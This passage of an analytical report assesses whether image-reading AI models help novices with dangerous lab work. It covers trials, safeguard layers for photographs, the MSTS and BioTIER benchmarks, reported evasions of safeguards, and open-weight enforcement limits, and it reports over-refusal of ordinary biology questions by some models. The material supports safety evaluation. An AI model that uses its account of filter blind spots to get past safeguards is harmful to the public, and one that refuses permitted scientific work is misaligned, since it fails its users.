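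Models are worse at the reverse task, turning written instructions into video. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video generators on laboratory procedures. Their videos often kept the scene and objects consistent but left out, reordered or hid necessary actions, especially in longer procedures. A beginner could easily mistake such a video for a real demonstration, so for now real footage is much safer to learn from.

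### Monitoring laboratories for danger

A model that can notice what is wrong at a laboratory bench can also protect the people working there. Laboratories cannot have a safety officer in every room all day, but a model monitoring a camera feed could warn someone who has left a flammable liquid uncovered or forgotten their goggles.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, tested how well models recognise such hazards. Staging real accidents would be dangerous, so they generated 1,207 artificial pictures from 362 written scenarios. The pictures are stills, so the test covers what a monitor would have to recognise at one moment but not how a hazard develops.

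For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote a structured description of the objects, their condition and how they relate, such as an open bottle near a burner. An image generator then turned the description into a picture. Human annotators checked the descriptions, and another model checked that the pictures matched them.

Seven models did well when given the description and much worse when given only the picture. They seem to have knowledge of what makes a laboratory dangerous but have trouble extracting the relevant facts from an image, a problem many models also had on VIALS.

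The full descriptions make the comparison somewhat unfair, because they label objects as flammable or breakable. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also tested the models on descriptions without these labels. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed hazards and false alarms. LLaVA-NeXT, a small, older model, scored 0.72 with the full descriptions, 0.54 without the labels and 0 with the pictures alone. The labels therefore account for about a quarter of this model's gap between full descriptions and pictures.

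Chakraborty and colleagues then trained two newer open models to focus on the relevant part of the picture and to describe the objects and their relations before judging the danger. This nearly doubled the F1 score on the artificial pictures and roughly tripled it on a very small set of real ones. The gain on real pictures is encouraging because a model could improve on artificial ones just by learning patterns specific to the image generator.

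A model that can detect when a chemist skips a safety step can also detect when a beginner skips a step the procedure needs to work. Developers therefore cannot easily remove the ability to spot mistakes without making the model worse at preventing accidents.

### The claim that beginners matched experts

Cong and colleagues also used LabOS to guide and record experienced scientists as they made cells produce more of a particular protein. The system then used the glasses to guide junior scientists through the same work. Cong and colleagues report that the junior scientists achieved an efficiency of over 80%, based on measurements of the protein.

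Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* adds that the novices had only one week of training with LabOS and that their results were virtually indistinguishable from experts'. The source is Le Cong, a project leader, who told the magazine, "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor."

If the claim is right, it is important because it concerns the results of real experiments rather than answers to questions. But Cong and colleagues do not report how many junior scientists took part, how many times they tried or what efficiency the experts achieved. It is also unclear whether Cong knew whose results he was comparing.

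The junior scientists may have been far from novices. They worked with a leading research group, and someone who already knows how to pipette and keep cells alive may need only a week to learn one more procedure, even without AI. They also had the group's equipment, materials and colleagues, which a person working alone would lack.

The study had no control group, so the AI's contribution is unknown. The junior scientists might have done equally well after a week with a colleague's guidance or a film of the expert at work. Even if LabOS made the difference, the benefit may have come more from the instructions on the glasses than from the camera. Giving some participants glasses that displayed the same instructions with the camera off would separate the two effects.

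Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who did not work on LabOS, told Scientific American that the direction was promising but that shared standards and validation would be critical. Stanford University's licensing page lists LabOS as a laboratory prototype. Controlled trials with novices provide better evidence of whether this kind of help changes what people can do.

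## Whether visual help changes what a novice can do

The fourth premise is that a novice gets further with a vision-language model than with a text-only model and existing material. Testing this requires comparing people who do bench work with the model to people who do it without. The LabOS claim about junior scientists was made without a comparison group, but other researchers have run trials with one.

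### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI (2024) and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), the American weapons laboratory, announced a joint study that July. They described it as the first experiment in a real laboratory to test models that process images and speech. According to Los Alamos, earlier tests had used written tasks and text alone. OpenAI expected GPT-4o's vision and voice to speed up learning, because someone unfamiliar with the equipment could show it to the model and troubleshoot through the camera instead of describing the problem in writing.

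The study used a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Volunteers had to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) stated that the findings show ways AI can raise the skills of novices, for both good and malicious ends, but it gave no numbers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reported them.

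The first volunteers in the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT that handled video, speech and text. They generally found it distracting and ended up relying on text instructions. Some disliked the interruptions or the voice, and some had trouble placing the camera so that it covered their workspace. The model also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers dropped this version. In the trial they report, volunteers typed their questions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, so the trial no longer tested vision.

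The imaginary red buttons suggest that the model relied on what equipment usually looks like instead of the picture. But there are no scores for the early version, and the switch changed both the model and the interface, so the new set-up may have worked better because volunteers no longer had to deal with a camera or because o1 had more knowledge. Romero-Severson and colleagues still think vision, video and voice will probably be essential to an AI assistant for people with little skill.

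Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part in the final trial. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet.

| | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These differences amount to one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, a lead for it at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what the volunteers could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot study and say it was too small for statistically significant results.

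### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

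Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

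Participants in the internet group could watch YouTube, read discussion forums and use image search to identify unfamiliar equipment. They could not post questions, so they had no way to show a failed experiment to other people on a forum.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), and five with only the internet (6.6%). The table also includes the two tasks outside the sequence. (Apart from the figures for growing cells and the core sequence, the percentages follow by arithmetic from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

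| Task | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result for the core sequence is weak evidence that models don't help, because only nine people completed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting even a rise to about 17%.

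The clearest difference was in growing cells. The model group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because having a model's help may have affected who dropped out.

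Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. They planned this analysis only after seeing the results, so it should count for less than the main comparison.

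More people in the model group also reached each of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, except the final step of assembling DNA. Models therefore seem to have helped novices get started and get further, but mostly not to finish within eight weeks. Given a year, a novice with a model might finish, or might get stuck at the same step as everyone else.

The results for growing cells also bear on the first premise. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, including sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet. Far fewer managed to assemble DNA. On that task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, errors that better reading of photographs would not have fixed.

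### Larger effects on written and computer tasks

AI makes a much bigger difference when novices don't have to do the laboratory work. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible procedure compared with those who had only the internet.

Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If p is the chance of success, then

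odds = p / (1 − p)

If 20% of the internet group succeed, their odds of success are 0.25, or one success for every four failures. Odds 4.7 times as high are 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%. That is only 2.7 times the internet group's success rate.

AISI does not give the internet group's success rate, so its result could describe very different situations.

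| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Range if the true figure is 2.8 to 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the result as "almost five times more likely". That figure is roughly right if hardly anyone succeeds without AI. It can't be right if half the internet group succeeded, because five times 50% is 250%.

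The figure also covers only writing instructions, which is one part of the job. AISI had a laboratory test some model-written procedures to check its scoring and says they were feasible, but this doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried them out.

AISI reports on actual laboratory work by novices in only two sentences, without numbers. It says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding doesn't establish uplift without a comparison group, because many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study grew cells successfully without a model. The second may partly reflect persistence, since a person who keeps working after a failure will ask more questions and also have more chances to succeed.

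*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer-based study that Scale AI's summary drew on. The study used eight sets of difficult biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

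Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare novices with models to experts who had only the internet, and the novices did better on three. The gain varied a lot between tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold increase on one virology test as the most extreme case, so a typical score probably rose by less than the 4.16 figure suggests.

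Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so the novices must not have gotten the full benefit of the models, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. Refusals were probably not the main reason, since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models that do so well on tests helped novices so little in the lab. Experts write the test questions and include the technical details a model needs. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In principle, a photograph could help with the first problem, as in the felt-tip example, so it would be especially interesting to know what the participants did with their cameras.

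### How much the images contributed

Hong and colleagues supplied participants with smartphones and laptops, and before the trial everyone had four hours of training in using AI, which covered image tools. In the model group, 60% uploaded at least one image to ChatGPT or Gemini. The true share who used images may be higher, because the data from Claude did not include uploaded files.

Hong and colleagues did not split the main result by image use. The model group had only four successes, so a split would have left little to compare. For growing cells, they found no sign that people who uploaded more images succeeded more often. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the number of uploads multiplied the odds of success by 0.95 (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

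Since 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, those figures imply a success rate of about 68% (range 57% to 77%) for a person who uploaded that many more images. The data are therefore compatible with images having helped quite a bit or not at all.

This kind of comparison could also miss a real benefit, because people choose when to send a photograph and may do so mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 beginners are struggling, and sending photographs raises a struggling beginner's chance of success from 40% to 55% and everyone else's from 80% to 90%. If 40 of the struggling beginners and 20 of the others send photographs, we would expect about 67% of senders to succeed, compared with 70% of non-senders, even though photographs improved every sender's chances.

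| | Sent photographs | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling beginners who succeed | 22 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| Other beginners who succeed | 18 of 20 | 24 of 30 |
| All who succeed | 40 of 60 (67%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

In this invented example, photographs help everyone, but participants who send them do slightly worse overall than those who don't. To avoid this problem, a study would have to randomly assign participants either to a group that can send images or to one limited to text.

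None of the studies compared people who could send a model images with people who could send only text, so none measured V − T, the uplift due to vision. Hong and colleagues measured V − N, the total uplift, since everyone in their model group could send pictures. The final Los Alamos trial, in which volunteers typed their questions, came closer to measuring T − N, the uplift from text alone. AISI and Zhang and colleagues also compared people who had models with people who had only the internet.

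Hong and colleagues' results put a rough upper limit on how much images helped. If text-only help did not make novices perform worse, images cannot have added more than the models' total uplift. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for that uplift runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so images probably added no more than about 7 points. If only the 60% who uploaded images benefited from them, the limit for that group would be about 11.5 points. For growing cells, the interval extends to a gain of 28 points, so images could have had a large effect.

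The assumption behind these limits may be wrong, because bad advice about DNA sequences may have slowed the model group and hidden a benefit from photographs. The limits also apply only to mid-2025 models and to people who had just begun using them for laboratory work. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the results a "snapshot" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and expects that further trials will be needed as models and their interfaces improve. The ability to crop and measure images, which helped Claude Opus 5 so much on VIALS, might make a novice's photographs more useful than they were in 2025.

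The participants' opinions give a little more evidence. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may be better than text for teaching sterile technique and what healthy cells look like. If so, visual information matters to novices, but videos already supply much of it, and a model would mainly add feedback on the learner's own cell cultures.

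People with some relevant training may gain more from that feedback than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. It notes that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with partial training is also more likely to photograph the right part of the experiment and to notice when the model's answer makes no sense. A trial limited to novices would not measure how much these users benefit.

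### Pictures in real cases of violence

Trials can't show whether people preparing violence send pictures to AI models, but news organisations have reported at least two cases in which they did. Both involve firearms, which fall outside the definition of weapons used here.

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on material from her chat history and on several sources who knew about it. About five months before the attack, she sent ChatGPT a photograph of a gun part she had 3D-printed. She seems to have been showing it off rather than asking for help. When she later had trouble with the part, she described the fault to ChatGPT, which offered advice. She also discussed home-made explosives with ChatGPT.

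The other case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), which analysed a year of the suspect's chats, he sent ChatGPT pictures of a pistol and ammunition on the morning of the shooting. He has pleaded not guilty. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that the state attorney's office released more than 13,000 messages between him and the chatbot. This corroborates the existence of the chats, but the account of the pictures comes from Mother Jones.

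Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards after AI chats were linked to the Canadian shooting and to suicides in Florida and Texas.

These cases confirm that people planning violence sometimes show a model their weapons, but they are poor evidence of visual uplift. Neither attacker is known to have needed the model's reading of a picture to overcome a practical problem, and the advice about the faulty gun part followed a description of the fault. A manufactured pistol and its ammunition are also easy to identify without AI. Judging a failed experiment is much harder, and Hong and colleagues' trial with novices remains the best evidence on how much a model helps with that.

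## Safeguards for image and video inputs

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial used models without the usual biological filters, but ordinary users get models with safeguards. The fifth premise is that these safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful help. When a user submits a photograph, the first question is whether any safeguard examines the image at all.

### Which safeguards examine the picture

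Developers layer safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The innermost layer is trained refusal, which means training the model itself to turn down certain requests. The model receives the image as visual tokens along with the text, so its refusal can depend on both. OpenAI tests these refusals with the forbidden text-and-image requests described earlier.

Filters are separate AI systems that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. OpenAI describes two for GPT-6 Astra, one of which it reserves for higher-risk uses. That filter tracks patterns in the numbers inside the model while the model writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check, and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Visual tokens affect those numbers too, so in principle this filter could react to a picture even when the question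 looks harmless.

The other is a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI writes that the monitor "scans messages in the conversation", which could include images or only the text around them.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs, but doesn't say whether they process images. When a classifier flags either, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers instead of Claude Fable 5.

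| Layer | What it works on | Does it examine the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Everything the model receives | Yes |
| OpenAI's filter on internal patterns | Numbers inside the model as it answers | Indirectly |
| OpenAI's two-stage monitor | Messages and answers | Unclear from OpenAI's description |
| Anthropic's biology classifiers | Requests and answers | Anthropic's post does not say |
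| Stricter rules for risky accounts | Signs of risk from the account's use | Only if an earlier layer did |
| Wider access for verified researchers | Who the user is | No |

A developer could also have one model describe the picture in words and pass the description to a text filter. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention this step in their descriptions of their filters. The filter would depend on an accurate description, and the model writing it would probably be the weak point. In the laboratory safety test by Chakraborty and colleagues, models judged hazards well from written descriptions but much worse from pictures.

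A filter on answers can work without the image when the answer names what the image shows. But much practical advice is generic. "Leave the plate another day" could apply to baker's yeast or to many other organisms, so a filter that receives only those words has little basis for judging whether the advice is harmful.

Layering safeguards helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose trained refusal misses 10% of harmful requests and a filter also misses 10%. Then 1% of harmful requests get past both if the misses are independent, but 10% do if both miss the same requests. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. But separate training cannot help when neither the picture nor the question contains any sign of harm.

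### Why a photograph rarely shows its purpose

Suppose a student, a clinic technician and someone who wants to hurt people each photograph a culture plate and ask why so little has grown on it. The three pictures may look the same, and the same answer may be right for all of them. A filter that has only the picture and the question would then have to allow all three requests or block all three.

Background details don't settle the matter either. A biohazard sign is normal in a hospital, and a bare kitchen table may belong to a teacher preparing a lesson about mould.

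Even if a filter correctly identified the organism, that would not show what the person meant to do with it. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the same germ that the vaccine protects against. Its other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter could flag photographs from projects like these and miss photographs from a harmful one.

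The rarity of harmful users makes this worse. In the usual form of Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after seeing the picture = odds before × L

where L is how many times more often harmful users send such a picture than harmless ones do. Suppose one in 100,000 people who photograph culture plates means harm. If L is 1, the picture changes nothing. If a filter finds some feature with an L of 100, which would be remarkably informative, the odds rise to about one in 1,000. Blocking every picture with that feature would still block about 1,000 harmless users for each harmful one.

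Video gives a filter more information than a still image, such as speech and the order of the steps, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. At one frame per second, a ten-minute recording contains 600 frames. If a filter judged each frame independently and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag 45% of harmless recordings of that length. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and a filter tends to judge them the same way. Judging the whole recording together avoids this problem, but the filter then has to follow laboratory work on video, and general models did badly at this on LabSuperVision.

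### What history and verification add, and what they cost

Conversation history can provide context that the image lacks. If the person with the culture plate asked last week how to make people ill, the model should answer the question about growth differently.

A user's history also gives a developer more than one chance to notice misuse. OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. For users it flags as potentially high risk, it can switch GPT-6 Astra to stricter rules, under which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.

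Counting flags across a user's photographs can catch an attacker even when the filter misses most harmful images, but it can also flag a harmless user who sends many photographs. In an invented example, a filter flags one in five harmful photographs and wrongly flags one in 200 harmless ones, independently each time. An attacker who sends ten harmful photographs has an 89% chance of at least one flag, but a student who sends 200 harmless ones during a course has a 63% chance. Acting only after two flags lowers the chance of action to 26% for the student and 62% for the attacker.

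This use of history requires keeping records. Photographs from a laboratory may show a patient's name on a tube, a colleague's face or unpublished results that the user did not mean to discuss. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes a model offered to vetted organisations, gives a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported the same requirement for Fable 5, which is open to the public. A hospital or drug company that is not allowed to let outsiders store its data would have to do without the model or get an exception.

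Anthropic plans a partial solution in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. The customer would keep the records but would still have to accept software checking its staff's conversations.

Developers can also verify who is sending the images. Anthropic has released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small set of vetted organisations. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also offers professionals other Claude models with more permissive rules for biology.

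In *BioTIER*, a study of how models respond to biological requests, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) recommend giving verified scientists wider access under their institutions' oversight. They warn that users may share or fake credentials, that oversight varies between institutions, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. For example, a trusted employee who turns to harmful work would still pass an identity check.

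Verification is better suited to stopping novices, because a person with no training and no laboratory would struggle to qualify. But schoolteachers, hobbyists and students whose universities have not signed up would struggle too. A model that can troubleshoot from photographs is most useful to these people because they have few colleagues to ask.

### What MSTS measures

Some requests are dangerous only when the image and text are combined. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such cases. For example, "Should I drink all of this?" is harmless with a picture of water but dangerous with a picture of bleach, and a filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two.

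The test has 200 photographs, each with two versions of the text, one asking for advice and one stating an intention. Two human annotators judged each answer. In August 2024, the three commercial models in the test gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of the 400 prompts on average. Seven smaller open models did worse, and the worst gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts.

Röttger and colleagues also counted answers that were "safe by accident". For example, a user said they planned to eat something and sent a picture of dishwasher tablets, and a model replied that it didn't know what the user was going to eat. On average, 28.5% of the open models' answers were safe only in this way. This safety disappears as models get better at interpreting pictures, unless their refusals also improve.

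Röttger and colleagues rewrote all 400 prompts as text alone and tested them on two models to isolate the effect of the pictures. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with pictures and 2.5% of the text-only versions. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of each set. Training a model to refuse a written request therefore doesn't guarantee that it will refuse the same request when a picture carries part of the meaning, but a developer can eliminate the difference.

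Automatic checking was much weaker. Of eight systems tested on detecting the unsafe answers that people had identified, the best, Gemini 1.5, found 68%, and nearly half of its alarms were false. One specialised safety classifier found only 5%. Current filters are probably much better, but to show this, developers would need to publish similar figures for images.

MSTS barely covers weapons directly. Its main headings are violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, suicide and self-harm, and a mixed category for topics such as conspiracy theories. Its prompts are also deliberately clear. Recognising the bleach is enough for a model to answer safely, but recognising every colony on a culture plate would not show why someone grew them.

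### What BioTIER measures

BioTIER is more closely related to weapons but has no images. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 249 of them for everyone and another 149 for the general public, though verified researchers may have good reasons to ask those. Models should always answer the remaining 144, some of which are deliberately close to dangerous subjects but still harmless.

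Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Individual models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any model. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to dangerous subjects.

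Caution did not always have this cost. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again a few weeks later, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first test | Hazardous prompts refused, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

For all four models, the share of harmless prompts answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore became much stricter about hazardous requests without becoming noticeably worse for harmless ones. The falls for the other two models are a reason to distrust old scores, since a developer can change the safeguards around a model without changing its name.

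BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Some of the answers it counts against a model may therefore be useless to an attacker. It also tests only single requests, while troubleshooting usually involves repeated questions.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies BioTIER to a newer model, describes all 542 prompts as text-only, and Marshall and colleagues plan to add images in later versions. A high BioTIER score may not carry over to photographs, because a typed request usually names the organism or method, while someone sending a photograph may only ask what went wrong.

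OpenAI's figures for biology show a similar trade-off. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests in one test, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. The increase is small in percentage points, but the rate of wrongful refusals doubled. These scores cover the model's own refusals, without the monitor, and OpenAI does not report them separately for images.

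### When safeguards block ordinary work

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request. The most striking example involving scientific images comes from VIALS. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked most of the everyday scientific questions, so Lau and colleagues could not score the model.

Such broad blocking was partly deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a narrower filter. It expected this to frustrate biologists but judged that misuse could do much more harm. On 7 August 2026 it announced a new version of the filter, which in its own tests reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

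In their brief note on the blocking, Lau and colleagues do not separate the effect of the images from that of the questions, or say whether the run came before or after the update. The note is good evidence that the safeguards blocked ordinary scientific work, but not that they misjudged images, because a filter that blocked anything about biology could have blocked these requests based on the words alone.

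The update probably would not have cleared all the questions anyway. Fable 5 still handed off requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. VIALS includes questions about how drug molecules bind to proteins, which the model may also hand off.

Handing a request to a weaker model disrupts the user's work less than refusing it, but it also withholds less help. Claude Opus 5, which answers in Fable 5's place, had the best tool-assisted score on VIALS. A user sent to it loses some of Fable 5's biological knowledge but still has one of the best available models for reading scientific images. If misuse depended mainly on reading images, this safeguard would do little to prevent it. Anthropic's case for it depends on the difference between the two models' knowledge and the advice they can give.

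A comparison of the newest versions suggests that safeguards can have little effect on performance outside restricted subjects. On a test of computer-based scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. The safeguards could still greatly hinder the few biologists whose work they block without changing the average much.

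### Getting past safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute reports that its testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. In a recent case reported by Digit.fyi, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, after which access to the model was temporarily restricted.

Safeguards can still be worth having if getting past them takes time and skill. A novice who needs help with a simple culture plate may not have that skill, and repeated attempts give account monitoring more chances to detect misuse. How much the safeguards protect depends on whether an easier source of help exists.

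### Why open weights limit enforcement

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer keeps them private, every request goes through computers the developer controls, so it can filter images, suspend accounts and check users' identities. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer's safeguards.

An open model comes with its trained refusal, because the weights encode it. But anyone who has the weights can change them, so the developer cannot guarantee that the refusal stays in place. The developer also cannot recall copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A company that hosts an open model for others can add its own filters, but the original developer has no practical way to make every host do so.

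Open models also refuse less to begin with. The best of them in BioTIER refused 47.1% of hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. It argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are available.

That argument is strong for reading images, since Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came within two percentage points of Claude Opus 5 on VIALS when both had tools. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because safeguards on those models can delay misuse until open models catch up. Large open models also need expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may deter some people who would use a free app.

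Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the most dangerous biological material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard remains more effective than the others after a model's weights are published, because someone with the weights would have to find that material and teach it to the model. It works for specific hazardous knowledge but would do little about general visual skill, because a model can learn to recognise a contaminated plate from photographs of baker's yeast.

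## What a sound evaluation would require

No published trial has compared novices who can send photographs to a model with novices who can only type, and many image tests lack a text-only control. Evaluators could fill both gaps with harmless experiments.

### The claim and the person

An evaluation should test a claim that specifies a person, a task, the help that person already has and what counts as success, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague a question to test. One such claim is that an adult with no laboratory training, given eight weeks and an internet connection, is more likely to grow a harmless culture if she can also send photographs to a model. The result could be different for a chemistry graduate or for someone who can ask a skilled friend.

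The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also starts from scenarios. Signatories agree to describe how a model could lead to serious harm, and to draw out its abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. But NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards institute, warns that evaluators may be unable to match an attacker's time, resources and expertise, and that imitating one realistically can be dangerous or unethical. As a compromise, evaluators can have volunteers work on a proxy task.

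One test cannot cover a whole weapons project. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability, then combines several tests to cover one route to an attack. An image evaluation should likewise score the five kinds of task separately. If half the questions in a test asked for the names of equipment and half asked for errors to be spotted, a model that could only name equipment would score 50%, and so would a model that could only spot errors, even though the second would be much more useful to a beginner.

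### Photographs a beginner would take

Test images should look like the ones a novice would send. Evaluators could show untrained volunteers a harmless experiment that has failed and ask them to photograph it with a phone for a friend who knows more. They should keep each volunteer's first picture, even if it is blurred, full of glare or aimed at the wrong part of the bench.

An expert should then photograph the same failures. If a model gives good advice on 60% of the expert's pictures and 35% of the volunteers', the difference comes from the volunteers' photography, and brief instructions on taking pictures might remove much of it.

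In real use, a model can request a closer view, but a fixed set of questions doesn't allow this. Evaluators can address this by photographing each failure beforehand from a dozen angles and distances, then supplying the photo closest to what the model requests.

They also need to know the true cause of each failure. This is easy with staged mistakes, but those may be too tidy, as with LabSuperVision. The set should therefore include some accidental failures whose cause someone has confirmed by repeating the experiment with only that one thing changed.

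### Private questions and open answers

A model may have learned a published photograph together with its caption. New, unpublished images prevent this, at least until they leak. Lau and colleagues are privately developing hundreds more VIALS tasks to refresh the test and keep models from overfitting to the public questions. An evaluator can also compare scores on old public questions and new private ones of equal difficulty. A large drop on the private set suggests the model had learned some of the public answers.

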